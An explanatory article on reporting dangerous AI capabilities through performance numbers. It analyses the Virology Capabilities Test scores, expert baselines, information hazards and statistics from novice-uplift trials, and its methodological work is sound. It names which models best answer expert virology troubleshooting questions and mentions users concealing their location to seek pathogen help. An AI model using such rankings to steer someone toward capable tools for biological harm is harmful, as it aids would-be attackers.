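# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities by performance numbers instead of category labels or methods

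## What is a performance number, and what does it replace in a public warning?

Governments, research groups and AI developers test AI models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm. The tests cover biology, chemistry, computer intrusion and a model's ability to act for long stretches on its own. The testers then have to decide what to tell the public about the results. They can publish a category label, which names an area or level of risk ("biological misuse", "High") without giving a measurement, or they can explain how the harmful task works. A performance number is an option between these two. It is a published figure that sums up how well a model, or people using it, did on the test. These numbers appear in model reports (also called system cards or model cards), which developers publish with a new model, and in government publications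 and the press.

### One finding at four levels of detail

In spring 2025, SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reported that OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with each expert answering questions in their own specialty. The test's researchers came mainly from SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety, which reported the result to a general audience in its *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. The finding can be described more vaguely or more exactly, and that choice affects who benefits from it.

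The vaguest way to report the finding is with a category label, such as "AI raises biological risk". The OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, came close to this. Its AI-written summary named the models and the concern but gave no score. Labels remain common. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* quoted Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, as expecting "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio", a reference to the Anthropic model whose cyber capabilities had caused alarm earlier that year.

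An ordinary reader learns from a category label that informed people are worried, and about which field. The reader can't tell whether the model is slightly more useful than a search engine or better than a professional, so much depends on whether they trust the speaker. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) observed that people take insiders' warnings as anything from humility to a hoax or a marketing stunt. He also cited five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, of users who hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. That figure counts attempts at misuse but doesn't show how good the help would have been.

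A category label doesn't help policymakers much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes their position as an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Policymakers can't tell from "raises biological risk" which of these errors they are closer to making with a particular model. Defenders (the people who build safeguards into models, screen orders for synthetic DNA or plan for outbreaks) and people who intend harm both learn which field is involved, but defenders don't learn how urgently they need to watch it.

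The performance number adds a comparison that needs no training in virology. Most people can imagine what it means to do better on a professional test than nearly everyone in the profession, and can at least begin to ask whether it should alarm them. A policymaker gets something else from it, namely a series. By SecureBio's account Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert on the VCT; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its version of October 2024, stood at the 75th percentile; then came o3 at the 94th. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outperformed every expert who had taken the test. The label "raises biological risk" would have fitted all four models equally well. (The rank can go no higher now, so only the raw score, 52.0% for the GPT-5.5 version against 43.8% for o3, can register further progress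 on this test.)

Defenders can act on such a figure too. According to the Center for AI Safety, which helped make the test and so is not an independent source, xAI added new safeguards to its systems because of the VCT paper. xAI had the whole paper, so we can't tell how much the number itself contributed. Someone who intends harm can learn from the 94% which product is good at something, but very little about what to do with it.

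The VCT measures how well a model advises on failed experiments. In each question something has gone wrong in the laboratory, and the model has to find the cause or choose the next step. About two thirds of the questions also include a picture. o3 did no laboratory work and designed no weapon, but readers could easily think it did if they saw only the number without a general description of the task. SecureBio said explicitly that the VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since researchers use all of its techniques every day for beneficial work.

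A policymaker who knows this can fit the remedy to the ability. SecureBio proposed that publicly available models withhold expert guidance on the methods most conducive to mass harm, while legitimate researchers and institutions keep access under more oversight. The Center for AI Safety relayed the authors' suggestion of know-your-customer checks. Either proposal would be hard to derive from the label "biological risk" or the figure "94%". A would-be attacker also learns from the description that models can help at the point where an inexperienced person gets stuck. That may be of little use to him, since anyone who has asked a chatbot why a recipe failed could guess it.

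The last kind of information is method detail, which covers the particular organisms, techniques, steps and remedies. Ordinary readers and legislators can do little with it. A small number of specialists could use it to design countermeasures, and an attacker with some skill could use it directly. SecureBio left a small part of virology out of the test because it judged the material too hazardous.

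### How a true warning can do harm

Public warnings leave some information out because true statements can be dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, it excludes the harm done when a newspaper garbles a performance number and wrongly frightens or reassures its readers. That harm calls for different remedies.

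Bostrom divided information hazards partly by the form of the information. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the details of a method. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the specifics, and sometimes just showing that something is possible is enough to encourage others to try it. A performance number is closer to an idea hazard because it doesn't explain the method but is evidence that a publicly sold tool can do part of the job.

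The attention hazard is more relevant to public warnings. It arises when merely drawing attention to an especially potent idea increases the risk, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker must search widely for the one most likely to succeed, and anyone who points to a promising area shortens the search. In his example, if public debate concentrates on defence against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a better prospect than explosives or chemicals.

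The category label is therefore less safe than it looks, because "AI could help terrorists make viruses" already draws attention to the danger. The figure of 94% adds a measure of strength and the name of a tool. Someone choosing between a label and a number has to weigh the risk of that added information, not the whole risk of raising the subject. Saying nothing also carries risk. Bostrom noted that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A warning that a capability is too dangerous to describe could invite the same inference.

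This shows only that a number could help an attacker. Bostrom catalogued harms but explicitly declined to estimate how common or serious they are.

### Benchmarks, baselines, uplift and threat models

The VCT is a benchmark of 322 questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark score can mislead on its own. o3 got 43.8%, which would be a fail in most university examinations, but is high compared with the human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same test. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialties.

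The word "described" matters in that definition. Some model reports claim performance above the human average without defining how expert the humans were, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for what such reports should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks. "Above the human average" could mean that a model beat students or that it beat specialists, which are different findings.

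Comparing a model with experts measures the model's own performance, but not what a person could do with its help. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance that access to a model causes, compared with ordinary tools such as web search. An uplift trial measures it by giving some participants the model and others only the ordinary tools, then comparing the two groups' performance. Ideally, the researchers assign people at random so that the groups do not differ systematically in skill or motivation. Giving the second group ordinary tools matters just as much, because without them the measured uplift would include help that a search engine could have supplied.

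A benchmark score or uplift figure indicates danger only when it is connected to a threat model, an explicit account of who might cause harm, by what route, and what help they would need. For a trained biologist whose experiments keep failing, good troubleshooting advice may be exactly what is missing, so the VCT result bears closely on that threat. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory benefits from the advice only if they can carry it out, which a test of the model's answers cannot show. McCaslin and colleagues therefore begin their checklist by asking whether a model report explains which capability and threat model a test is relevant to, and whether it states in advance what result would show that the capability is present or absent.

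### Three kinds of number

Published figures on dangerous capabilities come in several forms. One is a rank against experts, such as the 94% figure, which is the percentage of specialists in a group whom the model outscored.

An effect size, by contrast, comes from a trial with human participants and measures how much difference the model made to them. It compares people who have the model with people who don't, so it doesn't require a comparison with experts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sums up two years of testing and includes an effect size. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the report found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for a demanding virology task than those with only the internet.

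Tests of computer intrusion and autonomous work tend to yield a success count or a task length. A success count is the number of attempts a model completed out of a given total. A task length is the time a skilled person would need for a task the model can manage. The AI Security Institute, for instance, writes of tasks that take a human expert over an hour, though the model may finish them much sooner.

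### The case for numbers, and the doubts about it

Defenders of publication see performance numbers as a compromise, more informative than a label and less usable than a method. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the institute's figures as a way to "cut through hype and misinformation". *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. McCaslin and colleagues argue more generally that thorough evaluation reports give governments and outside experts the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little, and more time to prepare before a capability arrives.

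The compromise also depends on numbers being safe enough to publish, and the main statement of that claim comes from the industry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which reflects discussions among large AI developers, puts benchmark results and human baselines in the public tier and keeps in-depth methods for trusted networks. The Forum judges that publishing baselines "likely would not exacerbate risks". This is a considered opinion from the developers who know their own models best, but it is still an opinion, and a preliminary one according to the title.

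Whether the compromise holds depends on three things. One is whether readers can tell from the number how much harm to expect. A reader who had seen only "94% of virologists" could not have predicted either of two findings about novices. In a 2025 laboratory trial by the research group Active Site, access to models did not give novices the uplift that the benchmark ranks might suggest. A later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which Homeland Security Newswire listed in November 2026, found that the models had frequently given the participants incorrect advice. Yet according to Transformer, the AI Security Institute's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a model.

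The second doubt is that a number might leak useful information. An attacker might use it to choose a tool, or conclude from it that a plan he had dismissed is now feasible. Bostrom's reasoning makes this plausible, perhaps more so when a report ranks several models.

Readers can still easily misread a performance number, as the virology results show. On the VCT, o3 outscored 94% of the experts when compared with each one on only the questions matched to that expert's specialty, but it answered 43.8% of the full test correctly. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 performed twice as well as expert virologists on the subset of questions without images. The AI Security Institute reports that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This 90% is the margin by which the best models exceed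 the experts' performance, while the 94% is a share of experts. A hurried reader could mistake either figure for the share of questions a model answers correctly.

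## What does "better than 94% of expert virologists" mean?

The 94% figure comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has become a standard test. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three benchmarks that developers use most often to test for biological risk. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of their organisation's year, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks in model reports or risk frameworks, and that speakers referred to the VCT throughout a hearing of the US House Energy and Commerce Committee. The 94% figure depends on many choices about questions, people and scoring, several of which made the test especially hard for the virologists.

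### The questions and the scoring

SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology, and asked them for problems from their own laboratory work. By SecureBio's count, 68 of them sent in more than 500 questions. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by members of the project, gives 57 contributors.) Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with neither side knowing who the other was. People without the relevant expertise tried the questions with the help of web search, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

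The last filter affects how we should read the human scores. The virologists who later took the test could use the internet, but SecureBio had already removed the questions that a search could answer. Many of the remaining questions each drew on a problem that one person had run into in their own lab work, and that another competent virologist may never have encountered.

The word "expert" also covers a wide range of experience. SecureBio's recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and averaged just under six, so a second-year doctoral student could qualify. That is a reasonable standard for working in a virology laboratory, but a newspaper reader who sees "expert virologist" probably pictures a professor.

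Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used a revised version of the test, states that a question earns 1 point if the selected statements are exactly the true ones and 0 otherwise, and that the final score is the average over all questions. Someone who finds only four of five true statements therefore gets no points for that question. Someone guessing by coin toss would, on average, get a question with four statements right once in 16 tries and a question with ten statements right once in 1,024.

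A rough calculation shows how much this rule matters. Suppose every question had seven statements and a model judged each one independently, with the same chance of being right. The model would need to judge about 89% of statements correctly to get 43.8% of the questions fully correct, as o3 did. The virologists' average of 22.1% would correspond to about 81%. Real questions vary in length and their statements are related, so these percentages are only illustrative. Still, "wrong on more than half the questions" makes o3 sound much less knowledgeable than it was, and "twice as good as the experts" may exaggerate its lead on individual statements.

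### One virologist against a consensus

SecureBio gave each virologist questions that matched the specialties they had named, and according to AI Frontiers none of them had written or reviewed the questions they answered. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and others, reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The study gives an expert score of 22.2% on the VCT, so it presumably describes the same baseline.

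Barring test-takers from consulting colleagues is understandable in an examination, but virologists don't work that way. The SecureBio virologist who wrote up the results recalls that much of the laboratory work during his doctorate involved asking several people for advice, showing them images and notes, and proposing next steps. The test measures the ability to give this kind of help, but the people in the human baseline had to answer without it.

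The answer to each question is the solution a few virologists agreed was right. SecureBio therefore interprets the result as showing that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying their field's consensus, and that leading models are surprisingly good at it. It suggests that the models' training data contain a strong record of that consensus, scattered across papers, patents and online forums, and that a model gives its user something like "the wisdom of the crowd". On this reading, o3 resembles a well-informed group of colleagues more than a brilliant virologist. SecureBio hasn't tested this interpretation against alternatives, such as the possibility that the models reason better about the evidence in each question.

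If the reading is right, a team of virologists would be a fairer comparison for the model. SecureBio's account has no score for virologists working together, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) shows how much such a baseline can matter on a different test, of practical know-how at the stages of creating a biological threat. Every model scored above the 80th-percentile expert with a doctorate, who got 63%, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI could truthfully have used these results to report either that its models beat most experts or that they fell short of the experts.

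### From a score to a rank

In April 2025, SecureBio published scores and percentile ranks for two other models alongside o3's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% (81st percentile), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% (75th percentile).

The model's score covers the whole test, while the 94% is the share of virologists it outscored when compared with each one on that person's own set of questions. The difficulty of this comparison is the best reason to take the 94% seriously.

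The two measures can also rank models differently. AI Frontiers placed OpenAI's earlier model o1 at the 89th percentile, above Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 81st. Yet TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, lists o1 at 35%, below Gemini's 37.6%. If these figures all come from the same data, o1 outscored more experts than Gemini did despite giving fewer correct answers.

A model's rank also depends on how far apart the experts' scores are. If a group of virologists all score between 15% and 29%, with an average of 22%, a model that gets 31% beats every one of them. If their scores are instead spread evenly from 0 to 44%, the average is still 22%, but the same model beats only about 70% of the group. So reporting that a model outperformed 94% of experts doesn't show whether it beat them by a little or a lot.

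Neither SecureBio's account nor AI Frontiers gives the number of virologists who took the baseline test, but the published ranks narrow it down. If each rank is the share of the group that the model beat, rounded to a whole per cent, a rank of 94% requires at least 16 people. The two sources together give ranks of 94, 89, 81, 75, 67 and 53 for different models, and the smallest group that can produce all six is 36, though some larger groups, such as 64, also fit. In a group of 36, o3 would have beaten 34 people, or 94.4%. That would also explain why SecureBio wrote 94% and AI Frontiers put o3 at the 95th percentile, since one writer may have rounded down and the other up.

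This is an inference from rounding, but it gives an idea of how precise the ranking is. With 36 virologists, each person is worth almost three percentage points, and o3 outperformed only five more of them than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. If we treat the 36 as a random sample of virologists with similar training, the 95% confidence interval for the share that o3 would outperform runs from about 82% to 98%. The true uncertainty is larger because they volunteered for the project and so weren't a random sample.

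Small subsets also add noise. In its report on GPT-5.5, SecureBio placed the model at the 100th percentile on another of its tests, World Class Biology. But according to a figure caption in the same report, the model did not beat one expert, who had answered only two questions in their field.

### How exact is 43.8%?

o3's score has a margin of error because the 322 questions are a sample of those virologists might have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error for a proportion p measured on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n). With p = 0.438 and n = 322, this is 0.028, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 5.4 percentage points. o3's score on questions of this kind could plausibly be between 38% and 49%. The virologists' average is far below that range, so the main finding holds. Differences of two or three points between models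 are less certain, though somewhat more certain than the margin suggests when both models have answered the same questions.

Published error bars often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3% without defining the range. Scores in that report average at least ten runs, and ±0.3 is far too small to cover the choice of questions, so it most likely reflects variation between runs. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) resampled the data to obtain 95% intervals and got margins of six to eight points on a text-only version of the VCT. Meta notes that these intervals reflect both the limited number of questions and the variation in a model's answers. The two organisations' margins mostly measure different things, so they don't show that SecureBio's measurement was some twenty times more precise.

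The human score in these comparisons usually has no error bar. Meta's table lists the experts' score as 22.0 ± 0.0, which can't be right, because the score comes from a small group of volunteers who each answered only some of the questions.

The phrase "per cent better" is also ambiguous. o3's score was 21.7 percentage points above the virologists' average, which made it 98% higher in relative terms, or almost double. Both descriptions are correct, but the relative one sounds far more dramatic. The AI Security Institute's 90% for laboratory troubleshooting, measured against PhD-level experts, is a relative figure. A lead of 90 percentage points is implausible because it would require the experts to score 10% or less. A model that was 90% better would score 76% if the experts scored 40%, or 42% if they scored 22%. The institute used its own tests, so its 90% isn't a second measurement of o3's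 result on the VCT, although the two happen to be close.

### When the baseline changes

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify it. OpenAI tested it on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, which OpenAI describes as fully held out. It reported that all the models it tried, including versions fine-tuned to simulate misuse, scored above "the average human baseline (40%)". Nine months later, Meta used gpt-oss-120b for comparison in its own report. The model scored 40.7% on the 101 text-only VCT questions, against a human baseline of 22.0%.

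OpenAI's card shows the model somewhere above the average human, while Meta's table shows it scoring nearly twice as high as expert virologists. The tests are closely related, and most of the contrast comes from the human figure, which is 18 points lower in Meta's table. OpenAI's card doesn't explain who the humans were or how they answered.

The answer format may account for part of the gap. OpenAI's card calls the test multiple choice but doesn't give the scoring rule, and picking one right answer is much easier than finding every true statement. Another benchmark, ProtocolQA, shows how much the format can matter. AI Frontiers reports that human experts averaged 79% on ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions. When OpenAI made 108 of these questions open-ended, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%. The two groups of experts were different, but a difference in knowledge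 is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Meta's report also uses other open models as a baseline. Its Code World Model, a fairly small, free model for programming, scored 23.8% on the VCT questions, about the same as the virologists. Meta still concluded that the release adds no frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", because other open models already scored as high or higher. Reflection AI's Beam model scored 30.9 percentage points above the experts on the revised VCT, but the company rated its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited" after comparing it with twelve other open models. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would advance what open models could already do.

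This is a legitimate question for a company deciding whether to release another model, since withholding it gains little if attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. But the answer doesn't show the public how dangerous the models have become as a group. If every developer uses the others' models as its baseline, each release can look harmless while the overall danger rises. Someone who sees a score ranked against experts may therefore get the opposite impression from someone who sees the same score ranked against other models.

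| Test version | Human reference | Model scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VCT, 322 questions, April 2025 | 22.1% average, matched subsets | o3 43.8% | SecureBio |
| 350 related questions, August 2025 | 40% average | all tested models above 40% | OpenAI |
| Full VCT, 322 questions, April 2026 | model beat every expert | GPT-5.5 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Text-only VCT, 101 questions, May 2026 | 22.0% | gpt-oss-120b 40.7%, Code World Model 23.8% | Meta |
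| Revised VCT, 107 text-only questions, November 2026 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, Beam 52% | Reflection AI |

### Scores over time

Justen ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The best score on the text-only VCT questions rose more than fourfold over that period. Since o3 finished with twice the virologists' score, the best model at the start must have scored less than half of theirs.

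As on the VCT, several models matched or exceeded experts on the biology questions of two other well-known tests, GPQA and WMDP, and on a set of tasks about planning DNA cloning. Contrary to expectation, asking models to write out their reasoning made little difference to their scores, though models with built-in extended reasoning usually did benefit from it. But SecureBio points out that Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist before such models appeared, so extended reasoning cannot have given models their initial lead.

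Raw scores have since risen more slowly than one might expect from the ranks. TakeOverBench lists Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, at 43%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 48%. GPT-5.5 got the 52.0% in SecureBio's April 2026 test. By then, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had become the first model to beat all the experts.

In Reflection AI's November 2026 comparison of 13 open models, GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%, while Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro tied for third at 52%. GPT-5.5 has almost exactly the same score as Beam, but this doesn't show that open models have caught up with it, because the two models answered different sets of questions. GPT-5.5 answered the original 322 questions, most of which include images, while Beam answered 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 revision, which has 279 questions in all. Reflection AI warns against treating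 its results as scores on the full test. The comparison does support the conclusion that models anyone can download now get about two and a half times as many of these questions right as the virologists did.

### What a rank is worth once every expert is behind

Since 52% was enough to beat every expert, a later model could answer 95% of the questions correctly and still have the same rank as GPT-5.5. A perfect rank also doesn't mean that a model has gone beyond human knowledge, since virologists wrote every question and agreed on every answer.

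The raw score can still rise, but nobody knows by how much. SecureBio noticed that models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key on a few questions, and began to ask how to measure progress "on topics in which expert knowledge stops being a reliable yardstick". Justen found that scores on some older biology tests had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the official answers were wrong. If the VCT contains such errors, the highest score a model can realistically get is also below 100%, and a model at 56% may be closer to that limit than it seems.

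Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. A model may refuse to answer a question about viruses, and Reflection AI counts a refusal on the VCT as a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 refused none of the VCT questions, with the developer's biological content filter switched off for the assessment. On a related test about dangerous human pathogens, however, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. A low score can therefore come from a lack of knowledge or from a working safeguard. Readers need the refusal rate to tell which, because the two have very different implications for risk.

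SecureBio runs a public dashboard of scores, partly to detect when a test has stopped distinguishing between models. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of its AI team described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated". SecureBio has also built harder tests, such as World Class Biology, which asks for written answers to questions that only a handful of specialists could handle. SecureBio reports that a score of 14% already exceeds the average of biologists with doctorates. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. A new test that uses experts as the reference can saturate as quickly as the old one did.

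Testers can also report human judgement alongside the numbers. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, its biologists held long technical conversations with the model. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed human input. Such a judgement is less exact than a percentile and harder to compare between models, but it describes how the model helps experts, which even a rank of 100% doesn't measure.

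SecureBio itself says the VCT does not measure danger, and none of these steps changes that. The separate test on human pathogens comes closer, because biosecurity experts chose the pathogens for their potential use in weapons. Beam scored 61% on that test, against a human reference of 31%. But it still tests written answers about laboratory work.

People close to the project disagree about how much such answers show. AI Frontiers treats the VCT score as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, which would help an attacker as well as a researcher, and argues that public access to it greatly increases the risk. This holds only if people who receive good advice can act on it. SecureBio grants that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the same AI models can get a beginner far enough to ask them. Mueller and Donoughe are more cautious,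 and call the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk "an open question".

SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part in 2025 whether a model this good at VCT-like problems would speed up their laboratory work, and almost all expected large gains. But they had little experience to base this on, since all of them said they did not use language models in their work at the time.

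## What does the effect size of an uplift trial mean?

The effect size of an uplift trial measures how much the model helped. Such a trial can test expectations like those of the virologists who expected models to speed up their laboratory work but had not used one for it.

Two studies from February 2026 found very different effect sizes with largely the same generation of models. In a laboratory, novices with models did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task as novices without them, though the result was also consistent with no benefit. On written biology problems, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate". Part of the difference comes from arithmetic, and the rest from what a beginner can do with good advice.

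### Difference, ratio and odds

The laboratory study is the Active Site trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. One of its tasks was to keep cells growing in culture. Of the 77 people with models, 53 succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 with only the internet (55.3%).

The simplest way to compare the groups is to subtract one success rate from the other. This gives the risk difference, here 13.6 percentage points, which means that about 14 more novices in every hundred succeed with a model than without one. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad. Dividing one rate by the other gives the risk ratio, which is 1.25.

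The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. They were 53/24, or 2.21, with models and 42/34, or 1.24, without. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.79. A reporter could therefore accurately write of the same 153 people that 14 more in every hundred succeeded with models, that success was 25% more likely, or that the odds of success were 79% higher.

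Statisticians like the odds ratio because it works at any starting rate. If 40% of people succeed without a model, their odds of success can rise 4.16-fold with one, but their success rate can't, since that would be 166%. However, few people think in odds, and most will read "4.16 times" as a risk ratio, which is close to the odds ratio only when success is rare.

To convert an odds ratio into a success rate with the model, we need the success rate without it. If that rate is p and the odds ratio is OR, the rate with the model is OR × p / (1 − p + OR × p). For an odds ratio of 4.16, this gives the following results.

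| Success without a model | Success with a model | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4.0 | 3 points |
| 5% | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| 20% | 51% | 2.5 | 31 points |
| 40% | 73% | 1.8 | 33 points |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 | 14 points |

As the starting rate rises from 5% to 40%, the risk ratio halves while the number of extra people who succeed more than doubles. Neither measure is always the right one. The difference in success rates matters more if the concern is how many more people could do something, and it can't be calculated from a ratio alone.

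Risk ratios also have a ceiling, set by the control group's success rate. More than half of the internet group managed the cell-culture task, so the risk ratio could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with the model had succeeded. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols, so no more than about 20% of the internet group can have succeeded. The rise could still have been from 2% to 10% or from 18% to 90%, which would call for very different responses.

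### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site recruited its participants around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to one of two groups. The internet group could search the web, read forums and watch videos. The other group could do the same and also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

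The five tasks were modelled on stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and were not linked into a single project. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers registered their main outcome, completing three core tasks, before the work began. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 and the risk difference is −1.4 percentage points, so the group with models did very slightly worse on this measure.

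With nine successes in total, chance could easily have produced that result or its reverse. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio. If researchers repeated a trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This interval is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. "No significant difference" therefore means only that the trial could not distinguish the groups, which is a much weaker finding than that the groups were the same.

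The trial was less sensitive than its designers had intended. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and forecasters surveyed for a companion study had also expected far more successes than occurred. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues estimated that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 was about 36%. By the formula above, an odds ratio of 2 would raise success from 6.6% to about 12%, so the trial would have missed a near doubling almost two times in three.

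By a rough calculation, the model group would have needed about 13 successes, against five in the internet group, for the difference to be statistically significant. That is a risk ratio of nearly 2.6, so the main outcome could reveal only a very large uplift.

The cell-culture task had many more successes, so its result is more informative. Its risk ratio was 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.62. If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

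Those figures count everyone assigned to a group, including the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the 128 who attended nearly all sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, and this difference does pass the threshold for significance. This is reasonable evidence that models helped with this task, but it is weaker than the word "significant" suggests, because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, and leaving out the other 25 people weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

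### How one trial can give three headlines

Because so few participants had finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis that was not part of their original plan. They assumed that the effects on different tasks are related but not identical, and they allowed for differences in ability between participants. They estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42.

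The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, is a 95% credible interval. A credible interval permits the statement that most people wrongly make about a confidence interval: given the data and the assumptions of the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside it. The analysis puts the probability that models help at all at 85.5%. (That both intervals end at 2.62 is a coincidence. One is about finishing the whole core sequence, the other about success on a typical single task.)

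The trial's main result is 0.79 and its pooled estimate is 1.42 because they are based on different measures of success. The main result depends entirely on the nine people who completed all three core tasks. The pooled estimate uses every success on every task, and the group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks.

"No significant effect" is thus a fair report of the outcome the researchers registered in advance. "About 1.4 times" is their best estimate after pooling the tasks, and "probably not above 2.6 times" is the upper end of the range around that estimate. Someone could truthfully quote the first to reassure the public or the second to alarm it. The third is arguably the most useful to a policymaker because it limits how large the effect is likely to be. Even a trial too small to establish a modest benefit can show that an enormous one is unlikely.

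The limit applies only to novices, to models from mid-2025 and to tasks for which someone else had already bought the equipment and supplies. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Because 1.42 is a ratio, the success rate it implies also depends on the starting rate. It would raise the 6.6% who completed the core tasks without models to about 9%, and the 55.3% who managed cell culture to 79%.

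Success rates also leave out partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached each step in all but one case. These results overlap, because the steps follow one another and a person who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way. A more careful analysis puts the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. If an attacker has months to keep trying, getting further may matter more than finishing within eight weeks.

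### "4.16× more accurate" on written tasks

The other study, by Zhang and colleagues, involved 57 novices and no laboratory work. Ten had no scientific background and held degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Over two months, they answered questions from six biology benchmarks, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The researchers could therefore compare each person's results with and without models, which removes the effect of differences in ability between people. The other 47 had scientific training and could program. Each typically did one long computing task, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models.

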